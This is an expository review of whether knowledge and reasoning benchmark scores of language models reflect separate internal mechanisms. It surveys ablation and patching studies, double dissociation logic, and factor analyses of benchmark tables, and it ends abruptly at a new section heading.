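# Do knowledge and reasoning scores of language models reflect separate internal mechanisms?

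## The question and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers and outside evaluators compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Analysts often summarize a model's scores on many benchmarks with two numbers, one for how much it knows and one for how well it reasons. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model while it produces an answer. The question connecting these two lines of work is whether the two numbers correspond to two different sets of parts inside the model.

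The answer to "What is the capital of France?" appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model can recall it. A puzzle in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad requires the solver to work out the answer from examples. One such puzzle gives a few sentences of Chickasaw, a Native American language, with translations. *Ofi'at kowi'ã lhiyohli* means "The dog chases the cat", *Kowi'at ofi'ã lhiyohli* means "The cat chases the dog", and *Ofi'at shoha* means "The dog stinks". The solver must write "The cat stinks". Comparing the sentences suggests that the ending *-at* marks the subject, which gives *Kowi'at shoha*. Memory is not much help because so little Chickasaw text exists. Some olympiad puzzles even use invented languages, such as Centauri and Arcutan, which *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) mentions. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer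 Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) gave a language model both kinds of question and looked for different parts of the model behind the answers.

### Knowledge and reasoning

The two questions differ in how much a model must do to get from the available information to the answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines retrieving knowledge as recalling a relevant fact or concept with little or no change, and reasoning as deriving something through intermediate operations, such as inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree. On these definitions, a knowledge benchmark such as TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, mainly requires facts stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), little changed. A reasoning benchmark such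 as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mainly requires deriving the answer.

Most questions need both knowledge and reasoning. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a medical exam item about a 45-year-old mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's plowing tractor. He has never had asthma. He is pale and sweating, his pupils are contracted, and he wheezes in all parts of the lungs. The solver must choose the best treatment. This requires knowing that small pupils, sweating and wheezing together suggest organophosphate poisoning, that some farm pesticides contain organophosphates, and that doctors treat the poisoning with atropine and pralidoxime. The solver also has to rule out asthma and infer from the tractor that the man was exposed to a pesticide, which the question never mentions.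 Thapa and colleagues class the item as reasoning-heavy, but a model that lacked the pharmacology would still get it wrong, and its score would not show whether the failure was one of knowledge or reasoning.

A classifier trained to sort the questions of 11 biomedical benchmarks put only 32.8% in the reasoning-heavy group. These labels are rough. The classifier agreed with existing expert labels on 81% of a held-out test set, and a medical expert who sorted the same questions agreed on 79%. A rule based only on word count reached 72%, so the "reasoning-heavy" label may partly reflect question length. The mix of recall and reasoning can also vary within one benchmark. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that simple recall makes up about 2% of the US questions in the medical benchmark MedQA and about 70% of the Chinese ones.

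Some researchers try to control the mix of knowledge and reasoning in a test. For *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote 125 new rules for things like unfamiliar arithmetic symbols and altered ciphers, and put the relevant rule into each prompt so that stored facts would matter little. A model still needs ordinary arithmetic to apply a made-up operator, so the test still depends partly on knowledge. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead supplied the relevant facts alongside science questions. With those facts in the prompt, models without special reasoning training could beat their reasoning-trained versions by 10% or more. Some apparent reasoning failures on science benchmarks are therefore failures to retrieve the right fact.

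### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, the mid-sized open model that Fartale and colleagues examined, has 28 layers.

At each token position a running vector carries the results from layer to layer. Researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

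x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At the end of "What is the capital of France?", for example, a head can bring in some of the information the stream holds at "France". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream by adding its own vector. MLP layers play a large part in recalling facts, but the design doesn't reserve any component for facts or for inference, so any division of labour between them comes from training.

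A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. It can therefore combine several reasoning steps in two ways. In latent reasoning, it combines them within a single forward pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, it generates the intermediate steps as text that later passes can read. Anyone making a claim about "the reasoning part" of a model has to specify which kind they mean, because a model that writes out its steps may turn one hard inference into a series of easy lookups.

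### Ablation, patching and probes

Here, a mechanism is a set of parts inside one model whose operation causes a behaviour. The most direct way to look for one is ablation, in which researchers remove or neutralise a part and see which behaviours get worse. They may set the part's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. A drop in accuracy means little without a control, because removing almost any part can do harm. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares attention heads linked to particular steps of an inference with heads picked at random. In Qwen3 models, removing the linked heads reduced accuracy clearly more than removing random ones. In a Mistral model, removing random heads was also very damaging, so the loss from removing the linked heads was not evidence that they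 had a special role. Researchers also need to consider how much damage an ablation does. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an ablation shifts the model's probabilities for the next token.

Activation patching swaps where ablation removes. A researcher takes two prompts that differ in one detail, say 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and runs the model on both. The researcher then repeats the first run with one part's activation (its numerical output) copied over from the second. If the answer shifts from 101 towards 102, that part carries information on which the sum depends. Doing this for every neuron would take too long, so Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used an approximation, attribution patching:

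effect of a neuron ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂D/∂a

Here a and a′ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and D is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The gradient ∂D/∂a measures how much D would change if a changed slightly, and it can be computed for all neurons at once.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. Wang and colleagues trained one at every layer of three models to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question before the model had written anything. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, though the model may not use it. A probe can also miss information that is present, because the information is at another token position or in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. Probes take little compute and can suggest where to look, but testing whether a part of the model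 affects its output requires an intervention, such as ablation or patching.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists worked out how to infer structure from damage long before language models existed. An injury that harms task A but spares task B, a pattern called a single dissociation, doesn't show that A has its own region of the brain. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, cites a 1955 warning by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber that if damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination and leaves touch intact, vision may merely be "more vulnerable" to damage there. Davies also takes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't imply that the brain has two reading systems, because rare words are harder to read. Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inferences in Repetitive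 Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, similarly note that when experimenters disturb the brain with magnetic pulses, performance on a task may be unaffected only because the task is too easy to reveal the disturbance.

The worry applies especially to reasoning in language models. Suppose an ablation leaves every step of a computation, whatever its kind, with a 90% chance of being correct. The model would then answer a one-step recall question correctly 90% of the time, but a question that needs five steps in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵, if the errors are independent). The ablation would seem to damage reasoning in particular, even though it affected nothing specific to reasoning.

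Teuber's remedy was the double dissociation, in which one injury harms A but spares B and another does the reverse. The classic example comes from two patients. After surgery that removed parts of both medial temporal lobes, H.M. could still repeat six digits but could not store new events in long-term memory. K.F., who had damage to the left parietal lobe, learned new material normally but could recall only the first of two spoken digits. The dominant theory until then held that everything entered long-term memory through the short-term store, which made K.F.'s normal learning very hard to explain.

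Even this pattern can appear when recall and reasoning depend on the same part, a problem Shallice called a resource artefact. Suppose that as damage to that part grows, recall declines steadily, while reasoning holds up at first and then collapses. With made-up scores, light damage might leave a model with 70% on recall and 90% on reasoning, and heavy damage might leave it with 40% and 10%. Recall is the lower score after light damage and reasoning is the lower score after heavy damage, even though both tasks use the same part. To guard against this, researchers can also compare the two ablations on each task. One ablation has to leave recall lower than the other does, and the other has to leave reasoning lower. In the example, heavy damage gives the lower score on both tasks, so the supposed dissociation fails.

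A pattern that passes this check still doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. Two parts might both serve both tasks, with recall depending more on one and reasoning more on the other. Patients with blind spots in different places also form a double dissociation, and nobody thinks that each patch of the visual field is a separate module. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system whose components were damaged one after another, and reports that double dissociations in such a system typically do not reveal its modules. Davies takes the moderate view that a double dissociation can favor one explanation over another without settling the matter, which seems right here as well. The comparison is at least cleaner in language models, because an interpretability researcher can damage copies of the same network and choose how severely, whereas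 a neuropsychologist has to assume that two patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries.

### Three conditions for a correspondence

For the split in the scores to match a split inside the models, three things have to be true.

Factor analysis infers unobserved variables, called factors, from the way benchmark scores rise and fall together across many models. It also gives each benchmark a loading, the weight that links the benchmark to a factor. A knowledge factor and a reasoning factor must appear again when analysts use a different sample of models and a different set of benchmarks. Otherwise, there is no stable pattern for a mechanism to explain.

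Showing that the mechanisms are separate requires a double dissociation within one model: disabling one set of components should harm recall and spare reasoning, and disabling another should do the reverse. Both effects must also appear on tasks that weren't used to find the components. Fartale and colleagues report a double dissociation. Disabling the "recall" components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, disabling the "reasoning" components lowered them by 3% and 14%, and random ablations of equal size lowered each by about 2%. But the dataset has only 60 prompts, 30 of each kind, and 15% of 30 is between four and five questions. Some of the reasoning prompts also require very little reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and must name the continent Paris is in, which it could do from memory. And although the abstract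 refers to three model families, the methods section describes experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B.

Han and colleagues ran a much larger test of carry-over. They found the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models, then measured how ablating one task's neurons affected accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the other task belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when it did not. But the domains were language and three kinds of reasoning (formal, social and physical), and did not include factual recall. The result therefore shows that functions can be separate inside a language model, but not that factual recall and reasoning are.

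Finally, the factors must match the parts. If TriviaQA loads heavily on the knowledge factor and GSM8K hardly at all, then ablating the supposed knowledge part should lower TriviaQA scores far more than GSM8K scores, and benchmarks with intermediate loadings should fall in between. Models that differ on the factor should also differ in that part, for instance in how much it contributes to their answers. Even a model with two separate mechanisms could fail this test if the differences between models came from something else.

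This match is the least tested of the three conditions. Factor analysis needs scores from many models, while ablation and patching need access to each model's internals, and few research groups do both. Wang and colleagues scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks but examined the internals of only three, without any causal tests. Han and colleagues came closest to comparing models. They repeated their analysis on GPT-2, an early model that fails their reasoning tasks, and found the broad division between language and everything else but not the finer one among kinds of reasoning. This fits a match, which would predict that a model without the ability also lacks the structure. But GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the other six models, and either difference could explain the result.

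## What factor analyses of benchmark scores find

A model that beats another on a mathematics test usually beats it on a trivia test too. Factor analysis can estimate how few factors account for such a pattern. Psychologists developed the method in the early twentieth century for human intelligence tests, and researchers now apply it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker.

### The factor model

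The analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The analyst standardizes each column, so that the average score becomes 0 and the variance 1, and then describes each row by the equation

x = Λf + ε

Here x is one model's list of standardized scores, one for each benchmark. The much shorter list f gives the model's level on each factor. Λ (capital lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, and it is the same for every model. ε (epsilon) is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, which consists of noise and whatever is specific to a single benchmark. The analyst observes only x and has to estimate the rest.

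The loadings can be estimated because they determine how strongly the benchmarks should correlate. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) assume that the factors are uncorrelated with one another, as are the unexplained parts of different benchmarks. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings on the first factor, plus the product of their loadings on the second, and so on. If there were only one factor, and TriviaQA had a loading of 0.9 on it and GSM8K a loading of 0.8, their scores would correlate at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The factor would explain 81% of the variance in TriviaQA scores (0.9²), and the other 19% would belong to ε. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations.

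Factor analysis uses only differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that every model in the table has to the same degree. A factor must also be shared by more than one benchmark. If a table has just one test of factual recall, the analysis cannot find a recall factor, because anything specific to that test is counted in ε.

Many of the analyses use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called a component, that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It does not separate variance shared across benchmarks from variance peculiar to one, so a single erratic benchmark can dominate a component. The two methods can give quite different results. When Maimon and colleagues ran both on the same scores, the similarity between components and the matching factors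 ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, where 1 means identical.

If all the benchmarks correlate positively with one another, the first component has a positive weight for every benchmark. The second component must then have positive weights for some benchmarks and negative weights for others. Because this split is guaranteed, the informative results are the size of the second component and which benchmarks fall on each side.

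### Rotation and the choice of models and tests

More than one set of factors can fit the same correlations. In a made-up example, a knowledge test loads 0.85 on a knowledge factor and 0.14 on a reasoning factor, and a reasoning test has the reverse loadings. The same tests can also be described with a general factor, on which both load 0.70, and a second factor, on which the knowledge test loads 0.50 and the reasoning test −0.50. Both descriptions imply that two knowledge tests correlate at 0.74 and that a knowledge test and a reasoning test correlate at 0.24.

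These descriptions fit the scores equally well. An analyst can turn one into the other by rotating the factors, which mixes the columns of Λ and leaves every predicted correlation unchanged. Most analysts choose a rotation that makes the table easy to read, with each benchmark loading heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. The common varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate. A split between knowledge and reasoning could therefore appear as two separate factors, or as a general factor plus a second factor on which knowledge tests and reasoning tests load with opposite signs.

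The analyst must also decide how many factors to keep. In one method, parallel analysis, the analyst generates random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps only the real components that are larger than the random ones. This helps guard against reading meaning into noise, but it gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases, according to research cited in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

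The range of models in the table has a large effect too. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and not much lower, at 0.68, for two from different categories. But these figures depend on the models included. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. If the models in a table came out within a few months of one another, their rankings can differ more between benchmarks, which leaves more room for a second factor.

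### Earlier models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did what they believed was the first analysis of this kind. They took the scores of 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of test results. Three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (how well a model predicts ordinary text) and reasoning.

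None of these is a knowledge factor, and the knowledge tasks did not all load on the same factor. Burnell and colleagues had labelled three tasks (WikiFact, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag) as tests of domain knowledge. The table gives their loadings, with MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and GSM8K for comparison.

| Task | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
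| WikiFact | 0.82 | −0.08 | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.15 | −0.06 | 1.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| MMLU | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

WikiFact, the most direct test of recall, loads on the same factor as summarizing news articles and judging the sentiment of film reviews. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, is grouped with school mathematics. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to use reasoning to reject a falsehood it has stored to do well on TruthfulQA. HellaSwag is a doubtful test of knowledge, since it asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

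TruthfulQA may load on the reasoning factor simply because two models, the largest versions of InstructGPT, did exceptionally well on it. Their reasoning scores were 3.58 and 3.11, on a scale where the average is 0. The next model scored 1.04, and the other 26 fell between −0.60 and 0.61. The factor therefore mostly separates these two models from the rest, and any task on which they did exceptionally well would load on it, whether or not the task required reasoning. The factor analysis also fit the data poorly. A common index of fit was 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis, better suited to small samples, gave nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

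In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They assembled 12 tests and expected four factors: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. The four-factor model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the correlations badly. They settled on a general factor that loads on all 12 tests and accounts for 66% of the variance, plus a weaker factor that covers the knowledge and reading tests, with an average loading of 0.50.

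This is the closest thing to a knowledge factor in any of these analyses, but the same analysis has no reasoning factor. The mathematics and reasoning tests share only the general factor, apart from a few links that the researchers allowed between some pairs of tests. A set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics has the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96.

The data give some reason to doubt even the partial split. Two of the three reading tests are MMLU's European and US history exams, and it is unclear how much they test reading rather than history. Scores on these two exams correlated with scores on the knowledge tests at 0.94 to 0.96. The mathematics scores were noisy. Two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam correlated at only 0.35, while the two history exams correlated at 0.97. Average scores on the two mathematics sets were 33% and 31%,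 and guessing among four options gives 25%. Half of the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and mathematics may have looked separate from knowledge partly because many of the models were close to guessing on it.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict how models would do on difficult tasks from their scores on ordinary ones. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the scores. The second, which they called reasoning, gave most weight to mathematics and code. The third mainly reflected programming.

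That second component may not reflect a split between knowledge and reasoning. MMLU was the only broad knowledge exam in the table, and most of the other tests concerned common sense. The sample also included CodeLlama and StarCoder, two models trained specially on code, and their inclusion would help to set programming apart. Ruan and colleagues say that this type of analysis depends heavily on the chosen models and benchmarks.

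Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, more than the other studies here. They named the factors with the help of language models that read summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Two of the names, "Specialized Domain-Knowledge QA" and "Grad-Level Scientific and Legal Reasoning", resemble a split between knowledge and reasoning, but the tasks don't divide that neatly. GSM8K loads on the knowledge factor (0.46), alongside the medical exam MedQA (0.80). TriviaQA, a nearly pure test of recall, appears under the reasoning factor (0.42), alongside GPQA (0.68), a set of graduate-level science questions. In their discussion, the researchers instead place TriviaQA under a third factor, for understanding long documents, so it's unclear where it belongs.

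All eight factors reappeared with little change when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, and leaving out any single task made almost no difference. When they kept only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. The factors are a fairly reliable summary of this table, but their names are a poor guide to what the tests in them require.

### Recent models

Most newer analyses use harder tests and stronger models, and the general factor still appears. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

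Epoch AI found a possible second dimension in data from its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance, and its listed weights are all positive and similar in size. The second component is only slightly above the noise threshold from parallel analysis. It separates agentic tasks from tests of vision and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running a factory in the game Factorio, a model works through many steps with tools.

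The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the joking name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all made by OpenAI. The component has no obvious connection to stored facts. Epoch AI links it to Anthropic's decision to focus on agentic coding. If that is right, the component reflects what one company chose to work on, and a developer with other priorities could make it disappear.

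*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses an even larger table, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though only 23.3% of its cells contain a score. The researchers hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions were best with two factors and got worse with more, so they describe the table as having an effective rank of 2. They also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps, where two components explained more than 90% of the variance, but the first alone explained 78% to 90%. These blocks were small, and the one with the most benchmarks, 13, contained only six models.

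All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor with the same sign. The second factor has coding and long-document tests at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Writing code and solving competition problems both require a model to derive an answer, so this factor separates some reasoning tests from others. It may also partly reflect the age of the tests, since the coding end includes older tests such as MBPP+ and the mathematics end includes the 2026 editions of the AIME and HMMT contests. Overall strength alone does not explain how models rank on this factor, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank above the much stronger GPT-5.5.

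Two other projects use hidden abilities mainly to save work. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, metabench keeps 3% of the questions from six benchmarks and still supports the same overall conclusions. It selects the questions with item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Sloth, by Felipe Polo and colleagues, predicts scores across benchmarks from a few hidden skills, including knowledge and reasoning. Good predictions would not show that those are the right skills, because rotating the factors changes their apparent meaning but not the predictions.

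Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether the general factor has weakened over time. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Later models are better at nearly everything, which alone could produce a general factor, so Krakauer also removed a linear trend in release date from each benchmark. The first component still explained 77%.

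The second component in the five-benchmark table explained 6.6% of the variance. GSM8K (0.62) and the programming test HumanEval (0.34) had positive weights, while GPQA (−0.56) and MATH, a set of competition problems (−0.43), had negative weights. MMLU, the exam with the broadest coverage of knowledge, had a weight of only 0.04. Since MMLU contributed so little and the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, had opposite signs, the component looks more like a contrast between easier and harder problems than between knowledge and reasoning.

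The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from splitting the models by date, this time using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that write out long chains of reasoning. Across all 22 models, it explained 93%. Krakauer interprets the second component in the newest group as "depth of search" against "breadth of recall", which would be close to a split between reasoning and knowledge. However, Krakauer accepts that the four models in that group are too few to confirm a second factor. The recall side also includes GSM8K and HumanEval, neither of which mainly tests recall.

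*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies item response theory with more than one ability to the results of 100 models on over 34,000 individual questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. A safety dimension is not very surprising, because ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a suite of safety tests.

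The reasoning dimension correlates at 0.97 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that still depends heavily on subject knowledge, but at only 0.70 with MATH. It also correlates at −0.89 with WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2 gives higher WMDP scores to models that lack this knowledge or refuse to give it, so the negative correlation means that models that revealed more of it also tended to score higher on "general reasoning". Because the dimension tracks knowledge so closely, it is a general factor rather than a specific measure of reasoning, at least for these models, all released by March 2025.

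A general factor can also coexist with many small ones. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using results from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which questions depend on which factors and then checks the fit. They preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure scored 0.95 at predicting answers left out of the fitting, against 0.90 for a general factor alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

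Hardy and colleagues treat MMLU-Pro as a knowledge test. Its separate factor grows with model size, while the factors for GPQA and for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, barely grow. But each of these factors covers a single benchmark by design. Hardy and colleagues did not test for a factor shared by several knowledge tests, so the MMLU-Pro factor could reflect the exam's format as easily as its content. They also found that flexible factor structures could still fit well when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark labels correspond to real abilities.

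### How often knowledge and reasoning separate

| Analysis | General factor | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Not extracted | Reasoning; comprehension; language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac | Yes | Knowledge together with reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | Yes | Mathematics and code; programming |
| Maimon and colleagues | Not extracted | Eight factors that mix knowledge and reasoning tests |
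| Haznitrama and colleagues | Yes | None |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Agentic tasks against vision and mathematics |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Yes | Coding and long documents against web search and competition mathematics |
| Krakauer | Yes | Easier against harder problems |
| Ai2 | In effect, as "general reasoning" | Safety |
| Hardy and colleagues | Yes | One factor for each benchmark |

None of the ten analyses finds a clean knowledge factor alongside a reasoning factor, and none finds a second component that clearly contrasts knowledge tests with reasoning tests. Most find a general factor plus something else. The two exceptions, by Burnell and colleagues and by Maimon and colleagues, result partly from rotating the factors to make the table easier to read, which spreads general ability over several factors. The average correlation between tasks in Burnell and colleagues' data was still 0.56.

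The factors found besides the general factor depend on which models and benchmarks are analyzed. Including safety tests produced a safety dimension, and including code-trained models produced a programming component. The first condition for a correspondence between scores and mechanisms is that the same two factors should reappear with different models and benchmarks, but so far only the general factor has done so.

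A knowledge factor could easily have gone undetected in the older tables. Ruan and colleagues and Krakauer each used MMLU, which mixes recall with reasoning, as their main knowledge test. Burnell and colleagues used WikiFact, but had no second test of plain recall that could form a factor with it. The table from Zeng and Papailiopoulos provides better evidence because it includes a category of knowledge and question-answering benchmarks. If models of equal overall strength differed mainly in knowledge versus reasoning, some of those benchmarks should lie near one end of the second factor. None is among the five most extreme benchmarks at either end.

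## Why a factor in scores need not be a mechanism

A factor describes how models differ from one another, while a mechanism describes how one model works, so neither implies the other. Factor analysis would miss a recall mechanism that worked equally well in every model, although ablation could find it in any of them. *ADeLe* (ADeLe Team, 2026) points out that factor analysis would also miss an ability that most models of a generation lack. The published analyses found no clean knowledge factor, but either result would have been weak evidence about how the models work internally.

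### Two made-up populations of models

Imagine a population of models with no separate parts, in which every neuron and attention head serves recall and reasoning alike. The models differ only in size (s) and in the amount of reasoning training behind them (t), which vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Their scores are

knowledge score = 0.8s + 0.3t + error

reasoning score = 0.3s + 0.8t + error

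The errors are independent and just large enough to give every score a variance of 1. Two knowledge tests then correlate at 0.73 (0.8² + 0.3²), as do two reasoning tests. A knowledge test and a reasoning test correlate at only 0.48 (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8). An analyst would find two factors and probably name them knowledge and reasoning, but the factors are size and training. No ablation could separate recall from reasoning in any of these models.

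Models could have one set of parts for recall and an entirely separate set for reasoning. If developers work on both at once, the quality of the two sets could correlate at 0.95 across models. If each test measures its own set as well as before, tests of the same kind would still correlate at 0.73, and tests of different kinds at about 0.69 (0.95 × 0.73). With 50 models, the sampling error of one correlation is about 0.07, so the gap of 0.04 would be hard to detect.

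The table shows what principal component analysis would give for ten tests of each kind.

| | No separate parts | Fully separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a kind of test | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between kinds | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Variance explained by first component | 62% | 73% |
| Variance explained by second component | 14% | 3% |
| Factors an analyst would report | Two | One |

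With 20 tests, the average component explains 5% of the variance, so parallel analysis would discard a component that explains only 3%. Anyone inferring mechanisms from the scores would find two in the models that have none and only one in the models that have two.

### What psychologists made of the general factor

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether a factor points to a mechanism. As Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) recount in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. In 1927 he proposed that a single general intelligence, g, gives rise to the scores. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern that typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity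 that causes the pattern. Whether that capacity exists is still disputed.

Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills people have learned. His distinction is the nearest human counterpart to the split between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac think the general factor in language models resembles crystallized intelligence and see little sign of fluid intelligence. But Cattell's two factors also come from differences between people, so they do not show that the brain has a separate system for each.

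Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. In his theory, which *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* outlines, the mind contains a great many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, which vary independently and equally across people. A test that uses each bond with probability 0.5 draws on about 500, and one that uses each with probability 0.8 draws on about 800. They share about 400, so their expected correlation is 400/√(500 × 800), or 0.63. In general, with N bonds and probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is

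r = Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

The expected correlation between two tests equals √p₁ × √p₂. A single factor with loadings √p₁ and √p₂ would produce the same correlation, so one factor fits the expected correlations exactly, even though no bond affects every test.

A third explanation, mutualism, starts from separate abilities that help one another grow. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe the growth of ability i by

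dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. The sum runs over the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.3, and their limits are uncorrelated and equally variable across people, their final levels correlate at 0.55 (2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²)). If all the Mᵢⱼ are equal, the model implies the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so scores from a single occasion are not enough to distinguish the two.

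Scores from several occasions can distinguish mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow, from g, a single general ability that underlies them. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than g or Cattell's investment theory, in which people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by saving copies during training and checking whether gains in knowledge predict later gains in reasoning.

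Thomson's theory also applies to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the bonds. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that the theory predicts general impairment after brain damage, while the actual impairment is sometimes very specific. Ablation can test the same objection in language models. In Han and colleagues' ablations, performance fell mostly on tasks in the same domain. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which every test is equally likely to use every bond, but not against a version in which related tests tend to use the same bonds.

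### Between people and within one person

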